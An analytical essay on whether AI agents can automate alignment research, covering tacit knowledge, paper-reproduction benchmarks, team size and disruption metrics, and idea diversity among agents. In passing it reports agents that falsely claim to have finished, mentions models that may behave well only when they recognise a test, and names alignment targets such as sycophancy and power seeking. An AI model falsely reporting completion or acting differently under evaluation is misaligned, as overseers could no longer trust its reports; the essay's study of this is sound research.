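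Nintil also describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons that American manufacturers tried to make again after several decades. They had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but it still took years and millions of dollars. The process depended on an impurity that nobody on the old team had known about. Asking experts can therefore fail just as reading their papers can, because they may not know everything their process depends on.

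These cases all involve equipment, but Feynman diagrams need only pen and paper. They are line drawings that help physicists keep track of long calculations about particles. Each line and junction stands for a factor in an equation. When Richard Feynman presented them at a private meeting in 1948, hardly anyone could follow. Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague who had spent months talking with him, soon published step-by-step rules for using them.

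Even so, the diagrams spread mainly through people. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser counts 114 authors who used them in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. Researchers who had learned the method from Dyson at Princeton, or people they had trained, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt with Feynman directly. At the University of Pennsylvania, which had nobody from this network, a student was advised to change his thesis topic or leave graduate school.

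The spread of Feynman diagrams is the historical case closest to machine learning, since the work consisted entirely of manipulating symbols. But low uptake among outsiders does not prove that they were unable to learn the diagrams. Some may have seen no reason to, and Kaiser notes that older physicists in general did not retrain. The Soviet Union offers a partial check, because its physicists were cut off by politics rather than by talent or taste. They did not adopt the diagrams at a pace close to that of other countries until face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s. But the Cold War restricted much else besides workshops, and those restrictions may also have contributed to the delay.

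### Star scientists and mentors

Some economists have used deaths to estimate how much contact matters on average, which case studies cannot show. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Strong scientists tend to choose each other as partners, so a simple comparison would mix the benefit of collaboration with the collaborators' own ability. A sudden death ends the partnership for reasons unrelated to the survivor. The survivors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The size of the drop depended more on how close the two scientists' subjects were than on whether they worked in the same place.

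It is less clear that the survivors had lost access to tacit knowledge, because people keep the skills they learned from a colleague after that colleague dies. The lasting drop suggests that the star had been continuously supplying something else, perhaps new ideas, advice, or influence over grants and journals.

Close-knit groups can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published less in those subfields, but outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

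In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) looked more directly at training. They used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists to compare two groups of similar students. One group had trained with mentors who later won a major prize, and the other with mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. Those who did best worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentor, so they had probably learned something more general than how to continue the mentor's project.

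But researchers can match people only on what the records contain. A perceptive student may choose the better of two mentors with identical CVs, and a perceptive mentor may do the same with students. Prizes and academy elections also depend on nominations, where a well-known mentor can help. The twofold to fourfold difference therefore probably overstates the effect of teaching.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

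Collins later decided that his early work had lumped together different kinds of tacit knowledge, and *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates them into relational, somatic and collective. People could describe relational knowledge if they made the effort, but they may be keeping it secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language or the conventions that let a cyclist get through traffic.

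Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because each requires time with someone who has it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge. He sees no way to spell out collective knowledge with current understanding, though he does not rule out a future breakthrough.

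*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of relational knowledge from the TEA laser, which needed a heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Builders who knew a successful group copied its odd arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept one of the leads short, so it had low inductance and hardly resisted rapid changes in current. Builders could copy the arrangement without understanding this. Physicists later described the difference in terms of inductance, and then anyone could learn it from a page.

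### What people can write down when they have a reason

Scientists often have little reason to write down the details others need to repeat their work. According to Collins, the first articles on the TEA laser did little more than claim priority. A later one was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it still phoned the authors first to check the tolerances.

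Nintil gives a more recent example, a 2019 paper on gene therapy in mice. The paper says the control animals ate a normal diet without specifying which one, and it leaves out the anaesthetic and the temperatures for a standard genetic test. Anyone repeating the experiment would need these details, which the authors could supply by email.

Collins proposed one easy remedy, which is for experimenters to report how hard their experiment was, including how many months it took, how many runs they made and how many runs a new sample still requires. If the Moscow group had published such figures, the Glasgow physicists might have been slower to trust readings from a single morning.

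Nintil goes further and argues that people can learn even what experts cannot explain if they see enough worked examples in context. For example, a cook may be unable to define when a quiche is done, but someone who watches many videos of the cook at work can learn to recognise it. The essay offers this as a hypothesis with indirect support. It bears on AI because language models learn in much the same way. They learned English from examples, without being given a complete set of rules. Linguists cannot fully spell out those rules, which are a standard example of collective tacit knowledge. So even if experts can't state a skill as rules, a model might still be able to learn it from text.

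The written record can't fully catch up with what researchers know. Collins and Thorne point out that research keeps producing new tacit knowledge at its frontier while older knowledge is being published. A new technique starts as a habit in one or two groups. A model trained only on published work will learn the established parts of a field better than the newest ones.

### What AI agents lack

Somatic knowledge is the easiest kind to deal with. Anthropic's agents wrote code, trained models and read logs, none of which takes a physical skill like judging how much grease to put on a thread. Experienced engineers do learn to spot a training run that is going wrong, but they do it by looking at numbers and graphs, which an agent can also see.

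Relational knowledge is a bigger gap, though agents can often fill it by quick trial and error. If a paper doesn't report the learning rate, for example, an agent can try ten. The Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions in three weeks, whereas in August five agents working on one alignment failure could make about 150 scored attempts in two days.

Learning by trial and error depends on knowing when an attempt has worked. A TEA laser either fires or it doesn't, which is one reason Collins chose to study it. Many questions in alignment have no such signal. When scientists dispute what the right result is, they can't use the result to tell who did the experiment properly. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Trial and error also becomes expensive with the largest models, and what works on small models may not work on them, as happened in April with Claude Sonnet 4.

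Agents can also leave fuller records than people do. The August experiment produced a searchable record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning. Such a log contains much of what Collins asked experimenters to report, including how many tries a result took and what failed. Developers can also use it to train later agents. Outsiders usually see much less. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

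Skills also spread differently among AI models than among people. Dyson's method spread as one postdoc after another took a job and trained new students. A developer who has trained a skill into one model can run thousands of copies that all have it, and the skill isn't lost when a researcher retires. But a discovery that an agent makes during a job reaches other agents only if someone saves it in notes they read or uses it in training.

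AI companies disclose little about how they train their best models, so an outside agent is in much the same position as a British physicist trying to build a TEA laser from a published article. An agent inside a company may have access to the code, old experiment logs and internal messages, but it would still miss things researchers only mention in conversation, such as that the team stopped trusting a certain dataset months ago.

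Collins and Thorne see the lack of collective knowledge as the main shortcoming of language models. Their example comes from a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard type of detector could not work as intended. One praised the writing and said most of the equations were well explained. But they all recognised the paper as fringe science and chose not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the author belonged to a circle whose members mostly cited each other, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgments over years of conversation in small expert groups, which language models do not take part in.

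Several of these clues do leave written traces, such as citation patterns and an author's publication record. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text, but they doubt that physicists would be comfortable relying on those criteria, because a statistical test of what is normal would also exclude every radical new idea. They also argue that models seem to get cleverer largely because human writing on a subject becomes more settled. This claim is hard to reconcile with the April experiment, in which agents discovered methods by testing them.

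They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science. In a field such as molecular biology, they say, researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress means solving large numbers of well-defined puzzles, and machines could contribute a good deal there. Anthropic's two experiments were partly like this, because people had fixed the question and the score in advance. Much of alignment research is less settled, and researchers disagree about which problems matter most and what would count as a solution. Judging which of those disagreements are worth pursuing is part of research taste.

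The August experiment offers only indirect evidence on whether agents need this kind of knowledge. Agents that began with an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But the researchers supplied their ideas as written proposals, which contain only what they had put into words. A better test would compare agents that had only read experienced researchers' papers with agents that had worked alongside the same researchers for months and had access to their meetings and corrections.

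### Agents that reproduce published papers

Reproducing a paper from its text is the closest machine-learning equivalent of building a laser from the literature. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results without using the authors' code. The team worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements, which covered whether the agent had written the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results matched. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model.

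Missing information explains only part of these low scores, because the agents also received notes clarifying points that the papers had left vague. Most of the models often stopped early, either because they wrongly thought they had finished or because they had met a problem they considered unsolvable. When the researchers removed the option of stopping early and prompted o1 to work step by step, its score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The Glasgow physicists had needed to learn a similar persistence from Checkhov.

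Gaps in the papers mattered more in *SciReplicate-Bench*. Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 tasks that involved writing code from descriptions of algorithms in 36 papers on language processing. The best system produced correct code for 39% of the tasks. The researchers identified missing or inconsistent descriptions as a key obstacle.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) helps to distinguish missing information from lack of skill. Its agents had to reproduce known improvements that make a small language model train faster. They struggled even when given detailed hints, including pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language), which suggests that a complete description would not have been enough for them.

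These models are all well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Agents improved quickly on CORE-Bench, an easier version of the problem that Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024. It supplies a paper's code and data and asks the agent to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. Code specifies many of the choices that a paper leaves out, and publishing it takes little effort. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved after an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. By the following August, Anthropic's agents were routinely turning ideas from the literature into working training runs as one step in a larger project.

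An agent that reproduces a paper also knows that the method reportedly worked, and it often has a published number to aim for. In new research, it has to decide without that knowledge whether a failed run means the idea is bad or the experiment needs another week. People find this hard as well. A physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to align that nobody would believe they could work unless they already knew it.

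## Do small teams make more disruptive discoveries than large ones?

A developer with a thousand agents could put them all on one alignment project or divide them among hundreds of small ones. A well-known study of human teams found that small teams tend to open new directions, while large teams extend existing ones. This seems to favour dividing the agents when the aim is to find new ideas, though alignment may need both new concepts and steady development. Critics have challenged the study's finding, and in October 2026 two of them reported the opposite.

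The original study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, Nature, 2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish two kinds of influence that a citation count does not separate. They compare two physics papers. A 1987 paper by Bak and colleagues is about self-organised criticality, in which systems such as sandpiles drift towards a state where small disturbances can set off avalanches. A 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues reports making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms share a single quantum state, out of sodium. The two papers have about the same number of citations, but most later papers that cite Bak do not cite the work Bak drew on, whereas those that cite Davis almost always cite its predecessors too. Wu and colleagues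 call Bak's paper disruptive and Davis's developmental. Developmental work can be just as important, and one of Davis's co-authors shared a Nobel Prize for theirs.

### The disruption index

The study used a measure that Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. To score a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
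- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The disruption index is then

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The disruption index runs from −1, when everyone who cites a paper also cites its sources, to 1, when they cite none of its sources.

Suppose F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60. The score is (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.20. Now suppose the paper had reported the same discovery with a longer reference list. Five of the 30 papers in F cite one of the added references, so they move to B. Other papers also cite the added references, which raises R to 160. The score falls to (25 − 15) ÷ 200 = 0.05.

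Most real scores are much closer to zero. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) puts the median at about −0.0001 and the average for Nobel Prize-winning papers at 0.1. To score high, a paper has to compete for citations with its own most-cited reference, and only about 1% of papers overtake it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA overtook its most-cited reference, which wrongly proposed a triple helix, and scores 0.96.

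The index also matched nearly all the choices of 20 scientists who named the most disruptive and most developmental papers in their fields. The sample was small, though, and the researchers had shown the scientists an example of each kind.

### What the 2019 study found

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, covered about 50 million works. It found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but the single authors' papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

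The pattern held in every period the study examined and in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database didn't cover because it covered only journals. Machine learning is one of those fields, so the study provides little direct evidence about research like alignment.

### Reference lists and citation windows

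Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* that the problem in the worked example affects the whole citation record. The average Nature article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Researchers also publish more papers each year, so each reference collects more citations. Both trends raise R and push scores towards zero. The published version, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), illustrates this with two papers that differ only in how often others cite one of their references. The score is 0.69 at a citation rate typical of the 1980s and 0.45 at one typical of the 2000s. Teams grew over the same decades, so a simple comparison could make large teams look less disruptive just because their papers are newer.

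To isolate the effect of reference lists, Petersen and colleagues compared two article formats in the journal PNAS, which introduced a longer online-only format in 2011. Articles in the two formats had similar team sizes and numbers of citations, but the longer ones averaged 57 references instead of 41. The longer articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

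Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for publication year, citations and length of reference list. Disruption now rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as noise.

Their scores counted only citations from the first five years. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) used the same kind of model and also found that larger teams were more disruptive, but the result reversed when they counted citations over a longer period. For 676,831 papers published in 2005, disruption rose with team size over five years but fell with it over twenty. For papers from other years, the relationship turned negative at about ten years. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that small teams' papers gain citations slowly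 at first, so a short window undercounts them. They kept the adjustments for reference lists and citations, so citation inflation alone cannot explain why large teams score lower over longer periods.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) tested how much such choices matter by running 320 versions of the analysis on one set of papers. The versions combined five variants of the index and four citation windows with different adjustments and ways of comparing authors. One variant places a later paper in B only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references, to filter out casual citations. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38.

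Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered defensible. These adjusted for citations, compared each author's papers with one another, and allowed at least ten years for citations to accumulate. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of them and significantly more disruptive in none.

The effect was tiny, however. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one who just made the most disruptive tenth was 30% of a standard deviation. A team's members therefore seem to matter much more than its size. Nearly all the papers came from the natural sciences and medicine, and about 1% were in engineering.

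### A new index reverses the result

Huang and Xie (2026) made a stronger claim in October in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. In 47 million papers, they found that the average disruption score dropped steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items, after which the score levelled off near zero. They then shuffled the citations between papers, which removes any information about which discoveries replaced which. About 85% of the drop remained, so most of it came from the formula used to calculate the score.

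They next removed references at random from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same mix of short and long reference lists as papers by single authors. Larger teams had scored lower before this change, but afterwards they scored higher, whether the citation window was two years or thirty.

But randomly deleting references can favour large teams. Suppose a team's paper has 30 references, one of which is the result it directly extends. If only ten references are kept, that one is deleted two times out of three. A later paper that cites both the team's paper and the earlier result then counts as citing the team's paper alone, which raises the team's score. Single authors' papers kept all their references, so they got no such boost. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores and changes which predecessors a paper appears to have, and they do not treat the exercise as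 an estimate of cause and effect.

Their data also don't fully support the premise that larger teams cite more. In the 1980s, single authors listed 24.7 references on average, more than teams of any size. But single authors also write more papers with very short reference lists, where the index is most sensitive to length.

Huang and Xie's second approach was a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. It applies the original formula to each reference separately and averages the results, so a long reference list no longer lowers the score automatically. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, from 2025, had already applied the formula to individual citations. On the new index, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

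To validate the new index, Huang and Xie used six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners and computer science papers that had won awards for lasting influence. They calculated how often a randomly chosen celebrated paper scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. With the new index, this happened 94% to 98% of the time. With the original index, it happened 73% of the time for Nobel papers, 55% for the computer science papers and only 26% for the journal Science's breakthroughs of the year.

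### The Bose–Einstein objection

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month. Their main example was the Davis paper, which extended an earlier success with rubidium atoms. The original index gives it −0.55, which fits that history. The new one gives it +0.61. The scores for four of its references show why:

| What the reference reported | Citations | Davis's score against it |
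|---|---|---|
| First condensate, in rubidium | Over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Parallel work in lithium | Over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap | About 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap | About 150 | +0.96 |

The average gives the optical trap as much weight as the discovery that Davis's team extended. Little-cited references also produce high scores almost automatically. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper, F is 900, B is 100, and the score is 0.80. A widely cited paper with many little-cited references will therefore look disruptive whatever its relation to the work it builds on.

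Lin and colleagues examined 511 Nobel papers. The original index classified 107 of them as developmental, but the new index gave 106 of those 107 positive scores. The new index's success with celebrated papers therefore does not show that it can tell disruption from development. The original index also became better at identifying Nobel papers when Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of its scores. Larger teams' papers get more citations on average, which could explain some of their advantage on the new index. Huang and Xie define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, but their main results on team size use the unweighted one.

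Lin and colleagues also compared papers that already had the same number of references, which avoids the problem with deletion. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to be in the most developmental 5%, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. This supports the 2019 finding that large teams develop, but it is weaker evidence that small teams disrupt, because the comparison covers only the developmental end of the scale. Heavily cited papers tend to score further from zero in either direction, so large teams could be overrepresented at both ends.

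The two groups still disagree about how the original index relates to the length of reference lists. Lin and colleagues found no consistent relation, while Huang and Xie found a steep one. Both used the same source of citation data but selected papers differently.

### How much of the finding survives

The evidence best supports a weak version of the 2019 claim. On the original index, with a long citation window and sensible adjustments, larger teams are slightly less disruptive. The opposite conclusion rests on random deletion and on an index on which the sodium condensate scores as disruptive. But the effect of team size is too small to help much in deciding how large a particular team should be.

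Even that conclusion depends on citations being a good record of which ideas replaced which, and researchers also cite papers out of courtesy or habit, or to criticise them. How disruption is measured can also reverse a result, as it did in another October study of about 206,000 scientists with long careers, described in the Chinese news report *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王方, 2026). As the scientists aged, they became less likely to publish highly disruptive papers, but their chance of publishing a disruptive paper that later work did not displace rose from about 1% to 2.2%.

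The dispute has barely changed how institutions present the original result. In November, Northwestern Innovation Institute's *Northwestern’s Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize* still listed the finding that small teams are more disruptive than large ones among the patterns Wang had uncovered.

### Why small teams might differ

Small teams may produce more disruptive work because they choose different problems, so the association between team size and disruption does not show that making a team smaller would make it more inventive. For example, a theorist can work alone, while a particle physics experiment needs hundreds of people and usually tests existing ideas.

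Wu and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing papers by the same author and adjusting for topic, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. But a scientist may pursue a speculative idea with one colleague and join a large group to follow up an established result. The kind of project would then determine both team size and the score. None of these studies assigned people to teams at random, so they cannot rule this out.

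If team size does matter, one possible reason is risk. The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that people in small teams take more chances because they have less money and fewer careers at stake. Another possible reason is that coordinating many people takes effort. Small teams may also combine sources differently. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) finds that how independent a paper's references are of one another statistically accounts for about half the association between team size and disruption. This breakdown has the same difficulty showing cause and effect.

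Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that cautious reviewers or the need to stick to a funded plan might explain this. But the papers they compared were published from 2008 to 2012 and the citation data ended in 2014, which is too soon to judge small teams' papers if their influence takes ten years to appear.

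A large team's make-up may also matter. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) again found that larger teams were less disruptive on average, but that they gained more from bringing together separate research communities. The study's figures imply that the disadvantage of size is less than half as large for teams one standard deviation above average in this kind of diversity.

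### Flat and tall teams

Two teams of ten can also work very differently. In one, two people choose the direction and eight carry out their instructions, while in the other, most members help decide what to do. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured this difference with the lead ratio, the share of authors who play a leading role. A team of ten with two leaders has a lead ratio of 0.2, and one with eight leaders has a ratio of 0.8. They call teams with a high ratio flat and teams with a low ratio tall.

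Xu and colleagues worked out the roles from 89,575 statements in which authors described who did what. Leading included conceiving and designing the study, interpreting the results and writing the paper. Supporting work included collecting data, performing experiments and commenting on drafts. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million other papers. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the ratios from the statements, so they are useful for averages but unreliable for any one team.

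Flatter teams combined more unusual topics and produced less developmental work. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the same person on teams of the same size. They leave the cause open, since a scientist may share leadership more widely on exploratory projects. Their measure of development is the disruption index with its sign reversed, so the dispute over reference lists affects it too. The result about unusual topics is based on keywords, so the dispute doesn't affect it.

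They also report that the share of tall teams grew from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. But *Not Just Large* (2026), which used 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found that teams became flatter in every country it covered. The periods and methods differ, so the trend is uncertain.

### What each result would mean for alignment

If small teams are better at finding new directions, developers should run many separate projects when alignment lacks the right concepts, for example for telling whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. Evans made a similar recommendation for research funding in UChicago News's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, saying that funders should act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank". Larger groups could then develop the projects that worked. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this sequence in their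 data, with large teams building on small teams' earlier successes.

If Huang and Xie are right, breaking a large project into small ones could be a mistake. New alignment concepts might come from combining specialists in machine learning, security and psychology, for example, and a large team can include all of them.

If team size affects disruption as little as Leibel and Bornmann estimate, developers can size teams to suit the task and pay more attention to who chooses the questions. This seems the most reasonable reading for now, although hardly any of the evidence comes from machine learning.

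A high disruption score is also the wrong goal for much alignment research. A careful replication of a safety result would probably score low, because later researchers would cite it together with the original study. But automated research will need many such replications for people to trust its findings.

### Why agents are not authors

Nine agents in a run differ from nine authors on a paper because agents running on the same model share their training and may have similar ideas, while each author has a separate education and career. The number of agents also depends partly on scheduling. Anthropic used nine agents for five days in April, but three agents could have done about the same amount of work in fifteen. Three scientists given three times as long could not be expected to have the same mix of knowledge as nine.

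Counting authors is a rough way to measure the size of a human team. In Wang Fang's report, Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University points out that a young researcher with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper, so readers can't tell from the list of names whose idea it was. Team size is even harder to measure with AI agents, because one agent can start several others for subtasks, and an agent that loses its memory between sessions may work more like several people who leave each other notes.

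Some possible causes of the human pattern do not apply to AI agents either. If small human teams take more risks because fewer careers are at stake, a large group of agents need not be more cautious than a small one. How much risk it takes will depend on its training and on what its instructions encourage.

A few researchers have varied the number of agents directly. In *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), the novelty of research ideas peaked with groups of eight. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) found no clear trend in novelty between two agents and eight. Both studies scored written ideas, so neither measured disruption, which depends on what other researchers do with an idea over many years.

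The distinction between flat and tall teams may be easier to apply to agents, because developers decide which agents can change a project's direction. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), flat teams of agents did better than hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks. Those tasks had known answers, so they did not test whether agents could find a worthwhile new question. Anthropic's experiments did not test this either, because people chose the problems and the measures of success, and the agents could not have changed the question however many there were.

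## Do many copies of one AI model explore as widely as many people?

Copies of one model share the same training, so they may all start with the same idea. In several recent experiments, agents that chose their own approach settled on a few methods. Developers can counter this by giving each agent a different direction or a fresh start. This variety has not always led to better results, and so far it has produced new methods far more often than new questions.

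### Why a field needs people who try different things

Suppose ten researchers can attack a problem in two ways. Approach A has a 60% chance of working and approach B has a 30% chance, and neither needs more than five people to reach those odds. If all ten choose A, the field has a 60% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance rises to 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%. But if each researcher picks the approach more likely to work, all ten will choose A.

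The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can help resolve this conflict, because a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may prefer a less promising approach with fewer rivals. AI agents lack this incentive unless developers recreate it, but a developer can order half the agents to work on B.

Communication can also reduce variety. In simulations published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that communities whose members all saw each other's results agreed sooner than less connected ones but settled on the worse option more often. A few unlucky early results could lead everyone to abandon the better one. In later models, this happened mainly when the problem was hard, for example because the options were nearly equally good.

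### Nine agents and eleven families of methods

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. They gave each agent in one team a different and deliberately vague research direction, and gave the other team none. To track variety, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles (combinations of several models). They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

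H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. Suppose six of the nine agents work on self-training, two on ensembles and one on distillation. The shares are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which contribute 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35 bits, so the entropy is 1.22 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy, here about 2.3.

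| What the nine agents are working on | Entropy in bits | Equally popular families |
|---|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |
| Six, two and one in three families | 1.22 | 2.3 |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 | 9 |

The team without directions soon narrowed to a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The team with directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score. But there was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The entropy also depends on how narrowly the families are defined, since two very different self-training methods count as the same.

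Preliminary tests suggested that the directions worked better when they were vague. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The pool was again heavily skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Further rounds of sampling and debate made the pool less skewed but did not fix it. An agent with only a general direction could change course after an early bad result.

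*ResearchGym* (2026) found similar repetition on five machine learning research tasks. One was continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, the agents always trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to whatever had mattered for earlier tasks. They gave their methods different names, such as SACL and ELoRA, which made the methods look more varied than they were. The agents rarely considered many ideas or searched the literature, although their instructions strongly encouraged both.

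Reviewers who score one idea at a time will miss this kind of repetition. Ding and colleagues point out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and still follow a few templates.

### When variety did not help

The agents in the August experiment also converged. Anthropic found that 98% of the agents' proposals on sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different main training method once it scored better.

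In a follow-up test on jailbreaks, giving agents different starting ideas made their methods more varied only briefly. Anthropic ran three kinds of team seven times each. The first started without a human idea, the second shared one human idea among five agents, and the third gave each agent a different one. Measured across eight families of methods, variety began at 1.9 bits in the teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits in those sharing one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to using little more than one family. They also reached similar scores.

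This seems to contradict the April result, and it rests on more teams, though only for one type of failure. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Anthropic told the August agents to try the human idea first but abandon it if something else clearly worked better, and they could see what was working on a shared leaderboard. The problems also differed. Researchers have already published many defences against jailbreaks, and an agent could test one with half an hour of training. When a good method is easy to find and quick to test, a field gains less from having people keep working on alternatives.

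Anthropic also tried to force the agents to be original in two extra runs, where an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Both new winners did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary winners. In Petri's simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

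The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41 on the same ratings, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners. Experienced people evidently also stay close to the literature. But these are AI ratings of single ideas, so they don't show whether the 28 researchers' ideas were more varied as a group.

### Fresh starts, assigned roles and mixed models

Copies of one model do not always settle on the same kind of solution. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming contest task. Each run mostly refined one kind of solution, but the eight runs settled on five different kinds. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The count of five is approximate because the clustering method requires researchers to choose the number of groups in advance.

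This suggests that part of the narrowness comes from an agent's history. Cai and colleagues therefore interrupted each run twice and started four copies from the files it had produced, with the earlier conversation deleted. They let the copies work for a while and continued with the best one. Over 13 tasks, this raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run to 0.78 at the same cost. Running four separate agents and keeping the best result scored 0.54. On the 11 tasks where they tested the two steps separately, deleting the conversation and making copies each helped, but doing both helped more.

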